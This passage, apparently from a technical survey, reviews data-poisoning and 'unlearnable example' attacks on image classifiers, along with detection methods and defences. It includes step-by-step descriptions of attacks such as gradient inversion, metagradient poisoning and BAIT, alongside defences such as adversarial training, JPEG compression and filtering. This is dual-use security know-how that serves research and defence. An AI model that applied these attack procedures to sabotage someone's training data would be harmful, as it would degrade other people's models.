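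Chan-Hon-Tong found that the loss of accuracy followed the share of changed images more closely. He applied one pass of the return favor algorithm to a randomly chosen half of the training images. The SVM's accuracy fell from 75% to 69% on CIFAR-10 and from 53% to 44% on CIFAR-100. Changing every image had lowered accuracy by 12 and 13 points, so changing half of them caused half of that loss on CIFAR-10 and about two-thirds of it on CIFAR-100. He reports that changing only 1% of the images had a "low influence" but gives no figure. He also reports no accuracy for an SVM trained on the untouched half alone, so the smaller supply of clean images may explain part of the loss.

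### Why clean images protect a network

For an SVM on frozen features, the share of images changed and the size of the changes trade off roughly linearly. Liu and colleagues' gradient measurements showed that this does not hold for a deep network that trains all its layers. Such a network can fit the training set using the perturbations alone only if every image carries one. Otherwise, the network still has a high loss on the clean images, so training continues until it has learned features that work without perturbations.

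This suggests a rough rule for networks. Let N be the number of training images, p the share that the poisoner perturbs, and A(n) the accuracy after training on n clean images. Then

$$\text{accuracy on the mixture} \approx A\big((1-p)N\big).$$

The rule is within 1.6 points of every figure in the table for p up to 80%. At 90% it is about 3 points too low, presumably because the clean images help the network learn from the visible content of the perturbed ones, which have correct labels. At 100% the rule no longer applies, since there are no clean images to correct the network. Training on a tenth of CIFAR-10 gives more than 82% accuracy, so a poisoner gains little until nearly all the images are perturbed.

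A saboteur can do even less damage if he can only add images to a collection the victim already has. The victim keeps all the clean images, so the right baseline is the accuracy of a model trained on those alone. In Fowl and colleagues' test, adding 25,000 perturbed CIFAR-10 images to 25,000 clean ones lowered accuracy by only 0.28 points.

A data owner can be satisfied if her own images contribute nothing to the scraper's model, even if the model still works. By that standard, the perturbations work reasonably well once the scraper has a fifth of the data in clean form. They don't stop the scraper from building a good model with other people's images.

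### Protecting one person's photographs

A data owner who wants a model to fail only on her own pictures doesn't need to perturb anyone else's. Fowl and colleagues tested this on the WebFace face recognition dataset, where each person is a separate class. They perturbed only the images of the people they wanted to protect, using the class-targeted attack with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy on the protected people fell from 86% to 8%. In the same setting, the error-minimizing perturbations of Huang and colleagues reduced it to 16%.

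This is consistent with the mixture results. Most of the dataset was clean, but every image labeled with a protected person's name was perturbed, so nothing in training forced the network to recognize that person without the perturbation. The protection therefore depends on the share of that person's pictures that are perturbed. The mixture results suggest that a few clean, tagged photographs posted by a friend could undo much of it.

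The protector in this test also had an advantage that an ordinary user lacks. Fowl and colleagues made the perturbations with a network pretrained on WebFace, probably including clean photographs of the same people.

### Attacks that change only a few samples

Attacks that may alter samples freely can do much more harm per sample. An early example is the back-gradient attack that Muñoz-González and colleagues published in 2017. According to Chan-Hon-Tong, it raised the error on MNIST from 1.3% to 2% by changing 3% of the training data, and to 4% by changing 6%.

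*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a far stronger attack, which directly optimizes the poisoner's original nested problem. A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to something chosen before training, such as a pixel value in a training image. It includes the influence of every weight update during training. In the experiment, a short training run of 12 epochs on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images gave 92.4% accuracy on clean data. Corrupting 1,000 of the images and their labels (2.5% of the data) lowered accuracy to 78%.

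Gradient Canceling, the attack from Lu and colleagues, lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in the same experiment. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, it had lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 13.73 points with 3% poisoned samples. The training procedures differed, and the gap is a good reason not to rank attacks by figures from separate papers. The metagradient attack also depends on an altered training procedure, whose outcome responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Its strength against a model trained with an ordinary procedure depends on how well the poisoned samples transfer to that procedure.

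Poisoning even 1% of the training data can be enough for an attacker who takes part in the training. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers an attacker who sees the model's weights at every step and adds new samples to every batch. The attacker can't see the other samples in the batch but has similar data.

1. Compute the average gradient g on his own clean data, and the standard deviation s of each of its coordinates across samples.
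2. Choose a harmful gradient. The most effective choice was g − zs, where the number z is set so that the victim's combined gradient moves as far as possible.
3. Search for images and labels S whose average gradient $g_S$ comes close to it, by minimizing

$$\big\|\,g_S-(g-zs)\,\big\|^2.$$

4. Add these samples to the batch, let the victim update the weights, and start again.

A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent diverged in three of four runs when poison made up 1% of each batch. With Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update, the attack only slowed training. At 1% poison, the network reached its best validation accuracy of 66.3% after 6 epochs, compared with 67.1% after 4 epochs without poison. At 20%, its best accuracy was 62.1%, reached after 22 epochs.

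The poisoned samples in the main experiment only had to be valid images with valid labels. The attack became weaker when Bouaziz and colleagues required the samples to stay close to real images. The table lists these results alongside those for small perturbations.

| Attack | Share of samples | Permitted change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return favor, one pass | 1% | ±1 per pixel value | "Low influence" |
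| Error-maximizing | 50% | ±8 per pixel value | 0.28 points below the clean half alone |
| Back-gradient | 6% | Not limited to small changes | MNIST error up from 1.3% to 4% |
| Metagradient | 2.5% | Images and labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy down from 92.4% to 78% |
| Inverted gradients | 1% of every batch | Any valid image and label, renewed at each step | Three of four runs diverged |

The attacker in the last row has powers that someone who only posts pictures on the web doesn't have. The result in that row is a worst case for systems that accept data from participants during training. The metagradient result is more relevant to a fixed dataset, but its attacker still has to know how the victim trains the model.

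### Victims that start from pretrained weights

Most tests of adversarial poisoning train the victim from random weights. In practice, people often take a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on their own data. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases for several attacks on CIFAR-10. The pretrained victim was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuning could change all its layers.

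| Perturbations | ResNet-18 from random weights | ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% |
| Error-minimizing | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Synthetic noise | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Game unlearnable examples | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

The second and third methods are later variants of error-minimizing noise, and the fifth uses a trained generator. BAIT is Li and colleagues' own method. Transferable unlearnable examples were almost the strongest attack on a network trained from random weights, but they lowered the pretrained network's accuracy by less than 2 points. An attack's rank in one column therefore doesn't reliably predict its rank in the other.

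The attack's effect also depends on the model's architecture, even without pretraining. Robust error-minimizing noise left a randomly initialized ResNet-18 at 15.18% accuracy but a VGG-11 at 47.68%. An attack tested on only one network may be much weaker against another.

Li and colleagues think the pretrained network already links visible content to useful features, so it can fit the labels without relying on the perturbations. As they replaced more of its pretrained layers with random ones, accuracy after training on the perturbed data fell steadily. Accuracy also depended on the pretraining data. With error-minimizing perturbations, a network pretrained on SVHN's house numbers scored 28.33% on CIFAR-10, while one pretrained on CIFAR-100's photographs scored 48.58%.

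BAIT trains the perturbations to override the image features that the pretrained network detects. Here $x_i$ is an image of class $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation shared by all images of that class. The method alternates between two steps on a pretrained crafting network.

1. Take a training step on $x_i+\delta_i$ with the correct label i, as the victim would.
2. Add another class's perturbation to the same image, and change that perturbation to lower the loss on the other class's label:

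$$\min_{\delta_j}\;L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_j),\,j\big),\qquad j\ne i.$$

The network should therefore classify a frog with the truck perturbation as a truck. Li and colleagues begin with the wrong class that the network rates most likely, move on to random classes, and finish with the least likely one. The victim's accuracy was 23.68% with only the first stage and 14.40% with all three. On CIFAR-100, the full method reduced accuracy from a clean baseline of 55.73% to 20.77%.

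The fine-tuned network scored only 84.10% on clean data, about 10 points less than a ResNet-18 usually reaches when trained from random weights, so the fine-tuning recipe was not strong. The recipe can change the result considerably. Li and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-50 had 57.54% accuracy after training on error-minimizing perturbations, while the one that Hapuarachchi and Xiong fine-tuned had 30.76%.

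### Freezing the early layers

Some victims start from a pretrained network and freeze part of it. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) froze different parts of a pretrained ResNet-18, which has four blocks of layers, and trained the rest on perturbed CIFAR-10 images.

| Perturbations | Random weights, nothing frozen | Pretrained, last two blocks frozen | Pretrained, first two blocks frozen |
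|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40% | 93.42% | 90.54% |
| Error-minimizing | 18.47% | 43.15% | 64.93% |
| Tangent kernel | 11.83% | 14.57% | 67.12% |
| Autoregressive | 13.91% | 12.41% | 79.27% |

Freezing the first two blocks nearly cancels the effect of autoregressive noise but lowers the score on clean data by 3 points. When only the last two blocks are frozen, autoregressive and tangent-kernel perturbations do almost as much damage as they do to a network with random weights. Pretrained weights evidently gave no lasting protection against these two attacks when training could change the early layers.

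Hapuarachchi and Xiong's pretrained network kept 55% to 58% accuracy against the same two attacks. This may be because their gentle fine-tuning changed its early layers little, whereas Wang, Ni and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, which let the early layers adapt to the perturbations.

Wang, Ni and colleagues also compared the features of a clean image and its perturbed version at successive blocks of a network. In a network with frozen early layers, the two sets of features had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two blocks. In a network trained from random weights, they moved further apart with every block. The researchers attribute this to frequency. Pretrained early layers respond mainly to broad, smooth patterns, which contain most of the energy in natural photographs, while the perturbations have relatively more energy in fine detail.

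To test this account, they pretrained networks with extra classifiers attached to the early layers, so that those layers had to respond even more strongly to visible content. With error-minimizing perturbations and CIFAR-100 pretraining, the victim's accuracy rose from 57.71% to 72.04%. With the strongest version of this pretraining, it reached 80.57%.

But early layers can't filter out all small changes, since ordinary adversarial examples of the same size easily pass through trained networks. A poisoner who knows that the early layers are frozen can design for them. Wang, Ni and colleagues did this by keeping the statistics of the early features close to those of natural images, and their perturbations left a victim with frozen early layers at 32.96%. When they instead crafted perturbations with one set of pretrained weights, the attack was much weaker against victims that started from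 other weights.

### A certificate for many possible victims

Every accuracy so far describes one victim and one way of training, but a data owner would like an upper limit on the accuracy any victim could reach. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) show why testing a single model isn't enough. They took a ResNet-18 that had been ruined by error-minimizing perturbations and fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, allowing only small changes to its weights. Accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 80%. It is surprising that such good weights lie so close to the ruined ones, though the accuracy itself is not, since Fowl and colleagues got 82.30% by training on a clean tenth alone.

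Wang, Xue and colleagues define the true learnability of a perturbed dataset as the highest clean accuracy of any weights that training might select:

$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f_\theta(x)=y\big].$$

Nobody knows the set Θ of weights that all possible training procedures could produce. If Θ contained every setting of the weights, the maximum would be the accuracy of the best possible network, and no perturbation could lower it. The certificate therefore covers a narrower set of weights.

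1. Train a network on the perturbed data and call its weights $\hat\theta$.
2. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to all its weights, and measure the accuracy on clean images. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Choose a confidence q and a distance η, and compute

$$\bar q=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

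4. Find the accuracy that a share $\bar q$ of the noisy networks do not exceed, with a small allowance for sampling error. This is the certified learnability.

Under the theorem, if the centre of the noise moves by any vector v of length at most η, weights drawn from $\mathcal{N}(\hat\theta+v,\sigma^2 I)$ will have clean accuracy no higher than the certificate with probability at least q. For q = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and η = 1, $\bar q$ is 0.994, so the certificate is close to the highest clean accuracy among the 1,000 noisy networks.

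Wang, Xue and colleagues also design perturbations to lower this figure. They add noise to the crafting network's weights while computing error-minimizing perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with the settings above, their perturbations have a certified learnability of 13.72%.

The guarantee applies to weights drawn at random, but a victim's weights come from training. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise with σ = 0.8 typically moves them a distance of 0.8 × √11,000,000, or about 2,650. When Wang, Xue and colleagues trained ten networks on the same perturbed data, corresponding weights differed with a standard deviation of about 0.01, which implies a distance of only about 33 between two networks. This is far more than the permitted shift of 1 in the centre, but far less than the distance almost any random draw would move. The researchers argue that the set covers such networks because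 each individual weight lies well within the range of the noise. However, the theorem only limits the accuracy of most draws, so it can't rule out a few much better networks among them.

Their recovery attack finds such exceptions. They report that a victim can restore most of the clean accuracy by moving the weights a distance of at most 1, even though the certificate for error-minimizing perturbations at that distance was 9.02%. Both results can hold because the victim searches for good weights instead of drawing them at random.

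The certificate also depends heavily on the network in the first step. When Wang, Xue and colleagues trained that network to tolerate noise in its weights, the certified figure rose from 9.02% to 15.17%. Their improved perturbations then lowered it only to 13.72%. A low certificate may therefore mean only that the noise made the network inaccurate. A useful control would be to compute the same certificate for a network trained on clean data. A figure near 10% would mean that the noise, not the perturbations, was keeping accuracy low.

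### Raising the Bayes error

Another approach tries to make the classification problem itself harder. The Bayes error of a distribution is the error rate of the best possible classifier for it:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)\Big].$$

It is zero if every input determines its label, and rises as the classes overlap. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, choose perturbations to increase it. Since p(c | x) is unknown, they estimate it from the labels of other training images, giving more weight to those with similar features. With s for the similarity between two images, the estimate is

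$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}[y_j=c]\;s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_j,x_i)}.$$

Projected gradient steps raised the estimated Bayes error on CIFAR-10 from 5.65% to 24.53%. A ResNet-18 supplied the features, and the pixel budget was 8/255.

A ResNet-18 trained only on perturbed images scored 28.12%, a weaker effect than many other attacks achieve. But with half of the images perturbed, it scored 69.68%, compared with 91.16% for the clean half alone. Adding Huang and colleagues' perturbed images to the same clean half gave 92.51%. The 21-point drop below the clean-only baseline contradicts the rough rule for mixtures, and no other small-perturbation attack described here causes a drop nearly as large. If other researchers can reproduce the result, a saboteur who controls half of a dataset can substantially lower the accuracy of a model trained on all of it.

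Zhang and colleagues' theory doesn't explain this result. They prove that, for small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error never falls below its starting value, even if some images must stay clean, but they don't prove that it rises by any particular amount. The proof also requires an objective whose gradient changes smoothly, while theirs contains a maximum over classes, which has a kink wherever two classes tie.

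A larger problem is that the Bayes error of the perturbed data limits accuracy only on perturbed data, but the victim's test images are clean. In the earlier mixture with 40,000 weak features, suppose the poisoner shifts every sample toward the other class, shrinking the class mean from μ to μ/2. The Bayes error of the training data rises from 1.3% to 13.2%. But the averaging learner's weights still point along μ, so with enough data it classifies 98.7% of clean samples correctly, as before.

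Error-minimizing perturbations make the training labels easier to predict and still ruin accuracy on clean images. Overlap between the classes, which is Zhang and colleagues' explanation, can't account for most of the damage they measured. An error of 24.53% would still allow about 75% accuracy, far above the 28.12% they found.

### A checklist for a claimed effect

1. Train on the untouched images alone, and subtract that accuracy from the accuracy on the mixture.
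2. Note whether the perturbed images replaced clean ones or joined them, and what share of each class is perturbed.
3. Repeat the test with several architectures, and with pretrained victims whose early layers are either frozen or trainable.
4. Check that each victim does well on clean data under the same training recipe.
5. List what the attacker had to know, including the victim's weights, training procedure and clean data.
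6. For a claimed guarantee, find out which weights it covers and whether it limits accuracy on clean images.

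## Detecting the changes and training in spite of them

### Comparing the score with trusted images

The easiest check is for the victim to train a model on the suspect data as usual, then compare its accuracy on the training images with its accuracy on a few labelled images that the poisoner can't have touched, such as photographs the victim took. Fowl and colleagues' poisoned ResNet-18 scored 99.99% on its training images and about 6% on clean ones. A hundred trusted images are enough to reveal such a gap, because an accuracy of 90% measured on 100 images has a standard error of 3 points.

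Validating on held-out suspect data does not work, because those images are perturbed too. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao trained networks on five kinds of perturbed CIFAR-10 data. The networks scored at least 99.98% on held-out perturbed images, but between 10.02% and 15.27% on clean ones.

Tracking the score on trusted images during training also helps. According to *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025), networks trained on perturbed data tend to peak at a high test accuracy and then finish lower.

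A model can score poorly on trusted images for reasons other than poisoning, such as a different camera. A good score doesn't rule out poisoning either. When Fowl and colleagues perturbed half of CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell by less than 3 points.

### Fitting a very simple model

A victim without trusted images can test whether a very simple model predicts the labels suspiciously well. A linear classifier can easily fit many perturbations, although it fits natural photographs poorly. Zhu, Yu and Gao train a linear classifier or a two-layer network on the suspect images and flag the dataset if training accuracy exceeds 70%.

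They also propose a brightness test. The tester subtracts 0.5 from every pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) in part of the dataset, trains a ResNet-18 on the result, and measures its accuracy on the rest of the dataset, which is left unshifted. A network that has learned from the pictures does badly after such a large change in brightness, but one that has learned the perturbations still does well, because the shift leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged. The table shows the accuracy in each test.

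| Images | Linear, CIFAR-10 | Linear, CIFAR-100 | Two-layer, CIFAR-10 | Two-layer, CIFAR-100 | Brightness, CIFAR-10 | Brightness, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53% | 31.71% | 57.33% | 26.52% | 49.08% | 42.15% |
| Error-minimizing | 99.99% | 99.37% | 99.77% | 83.94% | 97.85% | 100.0% |
| Error-maximizing | 82.48% | 37.41% | 97.52% | 83.34% | 99.96% | 97.56% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 78.49% | 40.25% | 99.41% | 89.94% | 99.10% | 97.84% |

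The linear test misses two of the three attacks on CIFAR-100. It also misses autoregressive noise on CIFAR-10, where Hapuarachchi and Xiong's linear model fit the poisoned images barely better than clean ones. A large brightness shift does expose this noise. In Zhu, Yu and Gao's experiments, networks trained on it kept at least 90.96% accuracy under shifts of 0.5 in either direction.

At the 70% threshold, none of the tests flagged any of the three clean datasets. The linear test missed six of the perturbed datasets, while the two-layer test and the brightness test missed one each. Three clean datasets are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, and the right threshold depends on the task. A linear classifier gets about 92% on clean MNIST digits, so the linear test would flag them as poisoned at this threshold. A tester should set the threshold using clean data of a similar kind.

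The tester should also leave out heavy data augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring that many training programs apply by default. With the strong augmentation common in contrastive learning, the two-layer network fitted 27.41% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 27.27% of images with robust error-minimizing noise, so the test no longer distinguished them.

Zhu, Yu and Gao support the linear test with a theorem about one simple attack, in which each class gets its own pattern of random +ε and −ε changes. With N images, C classes and d values per image, a linear classifier can separate the perturbed images perfectly with probability at least

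$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right).$$

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this expression is far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. With the same number of images and classes, it would become positive only if each image had about 253,000 values, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. The experiment is more convincing, because a linear classifier that used the ten patterns as its weights classified 49,963 of the 50,000 perturbed images correctly.

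All these tests weaken when part of the dataset is clean. The brightness test detected all five tested attacks when at least 60% of the images were perturbed, but only two at 40%.

### Finding the individual images

*Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tries to pick out the perturbed images from a mixed dataset. The method relies on a network learning the perturbations faster than it learns the pictures.

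1. Split the dataset in half at random and train a ResNet-18 briefly on one half.
2. Test it on the other half. Treat the images that it gets wrong as clean, and give each one a new label, such as "clean frog" instead of "frog".
3. Repeat with a new split and a new network. The extra classes teach the network to separate clean frogs from perturbed ones.
4. After several rounds, train a network only on the images that still have their original labels. If it correctly classifies an image that was set aside as clean, restore that image's original label.
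5. Continue filtering until a round relabels fewer than 2% of the images.

Yu, Zheng and colleagues define their published error rates as the share of clean images wrongly flagged and the share of perturbed images missed, but those definitions don't fit their accuracy figures. The rates do fit if the first is the share of flagged images that are clean and the second is the share of unflagged images that are perturbed. The next table uses this second reading to recalculate how many perturbed images the filter found on CIFAR-10 and, after the slash, how many clean images it wrongly flagged.

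| Share of images perturbed | Error-minimizing | Synthetic noise | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% / 0.3% | 6% / 2% | 3% / 2% |
| 40% | 72% / under 0.1% | 52% / 1% | about 0% / about 0% |
| 60% | 97% / 6% | 94% / 6% | 2% / 0.4% |
| 80% | almost 100% / 9% | 98% / 13% | 98% / 82% |

With 20% of the images perturbed, the published average error for error-minimizing noise is 11.4%, yet the filter misses about four in five perturbed images. These misses do little harm to accuracy, since a network with so much clean data learns well anyway. The failure on autoregressive noise is more serious because, with 80% of the images perturbed, the filter flags almost the whole dataset, including clean images.

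### Why adversarial training should work

A victim who detects perturbations in every image can't simply discard them, because nothing would be left. He can train in a way that makes small changes matter less. Tao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that adversarial training is a principled way to do this. For any classifier f, any clean distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and any perturbed distribution $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ within the poisoner's budget ε,

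$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The left side is the ordinary loss on clean data, which the victim cares about but can't measure. The right side is the adversarial loss on the perturbed data, which he can try to minimize. If the poisoner moved an image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the perturbed version and has the same label, so the worst loss within ε of the perturbed version is at least as large as the loss on the original. Averaging over all images proves the theorem.

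The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will make the right side small, and in practice it often stays large. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained on clean CIFAR-10 still fails on about half of the test images under attack, so a bound of that size would allow it to misclassify about half of the clean images, though its measured accuracy on them is much better. The victim also can't compute the maximum exactly, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation.

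Theorem 3 explains the effect in the two-class mixture of one strong feature and many weak ones. Tao and colleagues consider data whose weak features the poisoner has shifted either against the label or toward it. They compare the best ordinary classifier for this data with the robust classifier, which is the best linear classifier under an L∞ attack. The robust classifier makes fewer errors on clean data whichever way the features were shifted.

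With 40,000 weak features and a budget of 0.02, the shift against the label gives each weak feature a mean of −0.01. The robust classifier drops these features, and accuracy on clean data rises from 9.0% to 84.1%. The shift toward the label gives each weak feature a mean of 0.03, which the robust classifier reduces to 0.01. Accuracy rises from 98.4% to 98.7%, about what clean data would give.

### What adversarial training recovers

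Tao and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with both norms. At an L2 budget of 0.5, adversarial training greatly improved the clean accuracy of a VGG-16 trained on each of five kinds of perturbed data. It also helped four other architectures, except when a DenseNet-121 was trained on images with a random pattern for each class. The defence wasn't needed there because the pattern had not harmed the model.

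The L∞ tests used a ResNet-18, with a budget of 8/255 for both the poisoner and the victim. The table gives accuracy on clean images from a single run of each experiment.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| DeepConfuse | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| Each image pushed toward a wrong class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
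| Each image pushed toward its own class | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, toward a wrong class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, toward its own class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

With adversarial training, accuracy under every attack is within about 2.5 points of what the same method achieves on clean data. Adding random noise of the same size hardly helps, because the network can still easily detect the attacker's pattern. A pattern that changes all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 moves the image by 1.74 along the pattern's direction, while uniform random noise within the same limit typically moves it by only about 0.018 along that direction.

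Fowl and colleagues compared adversarial training with other popular defences against their class-targeted perturbations. The figures are averages over five ResNet-18 runs.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| Clean data, no defence needed | 94.56% |
| Adversarial training | 83.01% |
| Differentially private training | 24.61% |
| Mixup | 15.86% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 11.94% |
| CutMix | 10.09% |
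| Cutout | 8.11% |
| Random noise | 6.55% |

Differentially private training limits the size of gradients and adds noise to them, so small changes in the data have less effect on the weights. But when every image in a class changes the weights in a similar direction, the effects still add up. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so it also blends the perturbations in proportion to the labels they predict. CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and Cutout removes a patch, but most of the perturbation usually remains.

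### The price, and guessing the wrong budget

Adversarial training lowers the victim's accuracy by about 11.5 points in Fowl and colleagues' test. The loss is larger on harder tasks. They cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy falls from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training, even when all the data are clean. Adversarial training also takes roughly eight times the computation in Tao and colleagues' setup, because they take seven PGD steps for every training update and each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

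Collecting clean images may be a better use of money than adversarial training. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 gave almost as high an accuracy as adversarial training on the whole perturbed set. Tao and colleagues found on SVHN that extra clean images improve both ordinary and adversarial training, and they recommend combining adversarial training with extra clean images.

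The victim rarely knows the poisoner's budget. Zhu, Yu and Gao tried a range of training budgets against error-minimizing perturbations of 8/255, without data augmentation.

| Training budget | 0 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 10.09% | 10.13% | 18.64% | 69.92% | 76.53% | 72.13% | 67.23% | 61.70% |

Guessing the training budget too low is much worse than guessing it too high. A budget of 2/255 gives no protection, while 16/255 scores about 15 points lower than the best choice. The best choice was below the poisoner's own budget, a case Theorem 1 doesn't cover. Tao and colleagues saw the same under L2, where the best training budget against perturbations of 0.5 was about 0.4 for shared adversarial patterns, 0.25 for perturbations computed image by image, and 0.1 for random patterns. A smaller budget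 can be enough because the victim only needs to make the pattern unreliable, and a larger one removes more of the natural features.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong adversarially trained a VGG-19 on poisoned data with a budget of 4/255. Training the same way on clean data would give about 85% accuracy. Accuracy was between 79.94% and 85.84% on autoregressive, error-maximizing, tangent-kernel, DeepConfuse and synthetic perturbations, 72.41% on error-minimizing ones, and only 12.20% on the one-pixel attack. Changing a single pixel from black to white far exceeds any usual L∞ budget, so the theorem does not cover this attack.

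The success of adversarial training depends on which pixels the attack may change as well as how much it may change them. Tao and colleagues trained networks on pictures of a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit alone predicted the label, so an ordinarily trained VGG-16 relied on it and scored 49.1% when the digits were random. Adversarial training that let every pixel change by up to 0.3 didn't help, and accuracy was 51.6%. When they let the attack change the digit freely but not the photograph, accuracy rose to 91.2%. A victim who knows where the misleading pattern is can therefore defend against it even when it is large.

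### Removing the pattern by compression

Defences that need less computation change the images but not the training method. Image Shortcut Squeezing, which Liu, Zhao and Larson published in 2023, applies simple operations such as JPEG compression or conversion to grayscale. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, tested these and other defences with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of their results, averaged over three runs.

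| Perturbations | No defence | Adversarial training | Grayscale | JPEG | Strong augmentation | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 18.26% | 69.72% | 89.09% | 78.91% | 82.08% | 82.07% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 31.41% | 82.81% | 20.99% | 81.32% | 66.46% | 86.33% |
| Synthetic noise | 22.73% | 81.19% | 67.83% | 79.50% | 85.93% | 84.58% |
| Autoregressive | 11.68% | 83.80% | 38.87% | 81.33% | 45.83% | 87.16% |
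| Robust error-minimizing | 25.81% | 59.12% | 66.16% | 80.99% | 43.34% | 82.05% |
| One-pixel | 25.32% | 40.28% | 27.33% | 80.87% | 46.55% | 61.47% |
| Class-specific filters | 25.48% | 49.32% | 22.89% | 43.31% | 40.78% | 34.18% |
| Dual-branch | 13.26% | 24.96% | 10.18% | 28.88% | 19.55% | 57.49% |

Grayscale conversion replaces the red, green and blue values of a pixel with one weighted average, usually 0.299 of the red, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. A perturbation that adds 8 to the red value and subtracts 8 from the green changes the average by only 2.3, while one that adds 8 to all three changes it by the full 8. Grayscale therefore removes patterns made of colour contrasts but leaves patterns of light and dark. It gives the best result in the table against error-minimizing noise but does not help against error-maximizing perturbations.

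JPEG divides a picture into small blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each wave, most coarsely for the finest waves, so faint, finely detailed perturbations tend to round to zero. JPEG also weakens a single extreme pixel, probably because the pixel's effect is spread over all the waves in its block. The first six JPEG results lie within 2.5 points of one another, which suggests that the loss of natural detail limits accuracy more than what remains of the perturbations does.

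Class-specific filters survive compression because they blur each class in its own way, which changes the whole image rather than adding a faint pattern to it. Another defence in the same tests, which applies random distortions designed to counter this attack, raised accuracy to 72.02%. It was ineffective against error-minimizing noise, where accuracy was 19.49%.

Orthogonal projection targets patterns that a linear classifier can find. The victim fits such a classifier to the suspect images and treats its weights as estimates of the added patterns. For a pattern of length 1, written q, he replaces each image x with

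$$x-(x\cdot q)\,q,$$

which removes everything the image contains along q. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a test in which this raised accuracy on tangent-kernel perturbations from 40.78% to 82.21%. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, it gave 89.73% on synthetic noise but only 29.45% on autoregressive noise, which a linear classifier can't separate.

### Augmentation that looks for the pattern

Strong augmentation works by distorting the perturbation differently each time the network sees an image. UEraser (2023) makes several distorted copies of each training image and keeps the one on which the current network has the highest loss. A network that relies on the perturbation has a low loss while the pattern is intact, so the highest-loss copy is probably one in which the distortion has broken the pattern. UEraser chooses from only three families of distortion, including shuffled colour channels.

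Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, try to learn the best distortions from a larger set of up to 18. They first train a ResNet-18 on the perturbed data until it relies on the perturbations. They then freeze it and adjust the settings θ of a distortion T to maximize

$$L\big(f(T_\theta(x)),y\big)-\lambda_1\|\phi(T_\theta(x))-\phi(x)\|^2-\lambda_2\|T_\theta(x)-x\|^2.$$

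The first term rewards distortions that make the frozen network fail. The other two keep the distorted image close to the original in its pixels and in the features φ of another trained network. To make the choice of operations differentiable, the method applies all of them and takes a weighted average of the results, then adjusts the weights by gradient ascent. When training the victim model, it draws single operations at random according to those weights.

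As a control, Dang and colleagues drew distortions at random from the same set. The next table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images, with distortions learned from error-minimizing data.

| Perturbations | Learned distortions | Random distortions | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 80.0% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |
| DeepConfuse | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |
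| Tangent kernel | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
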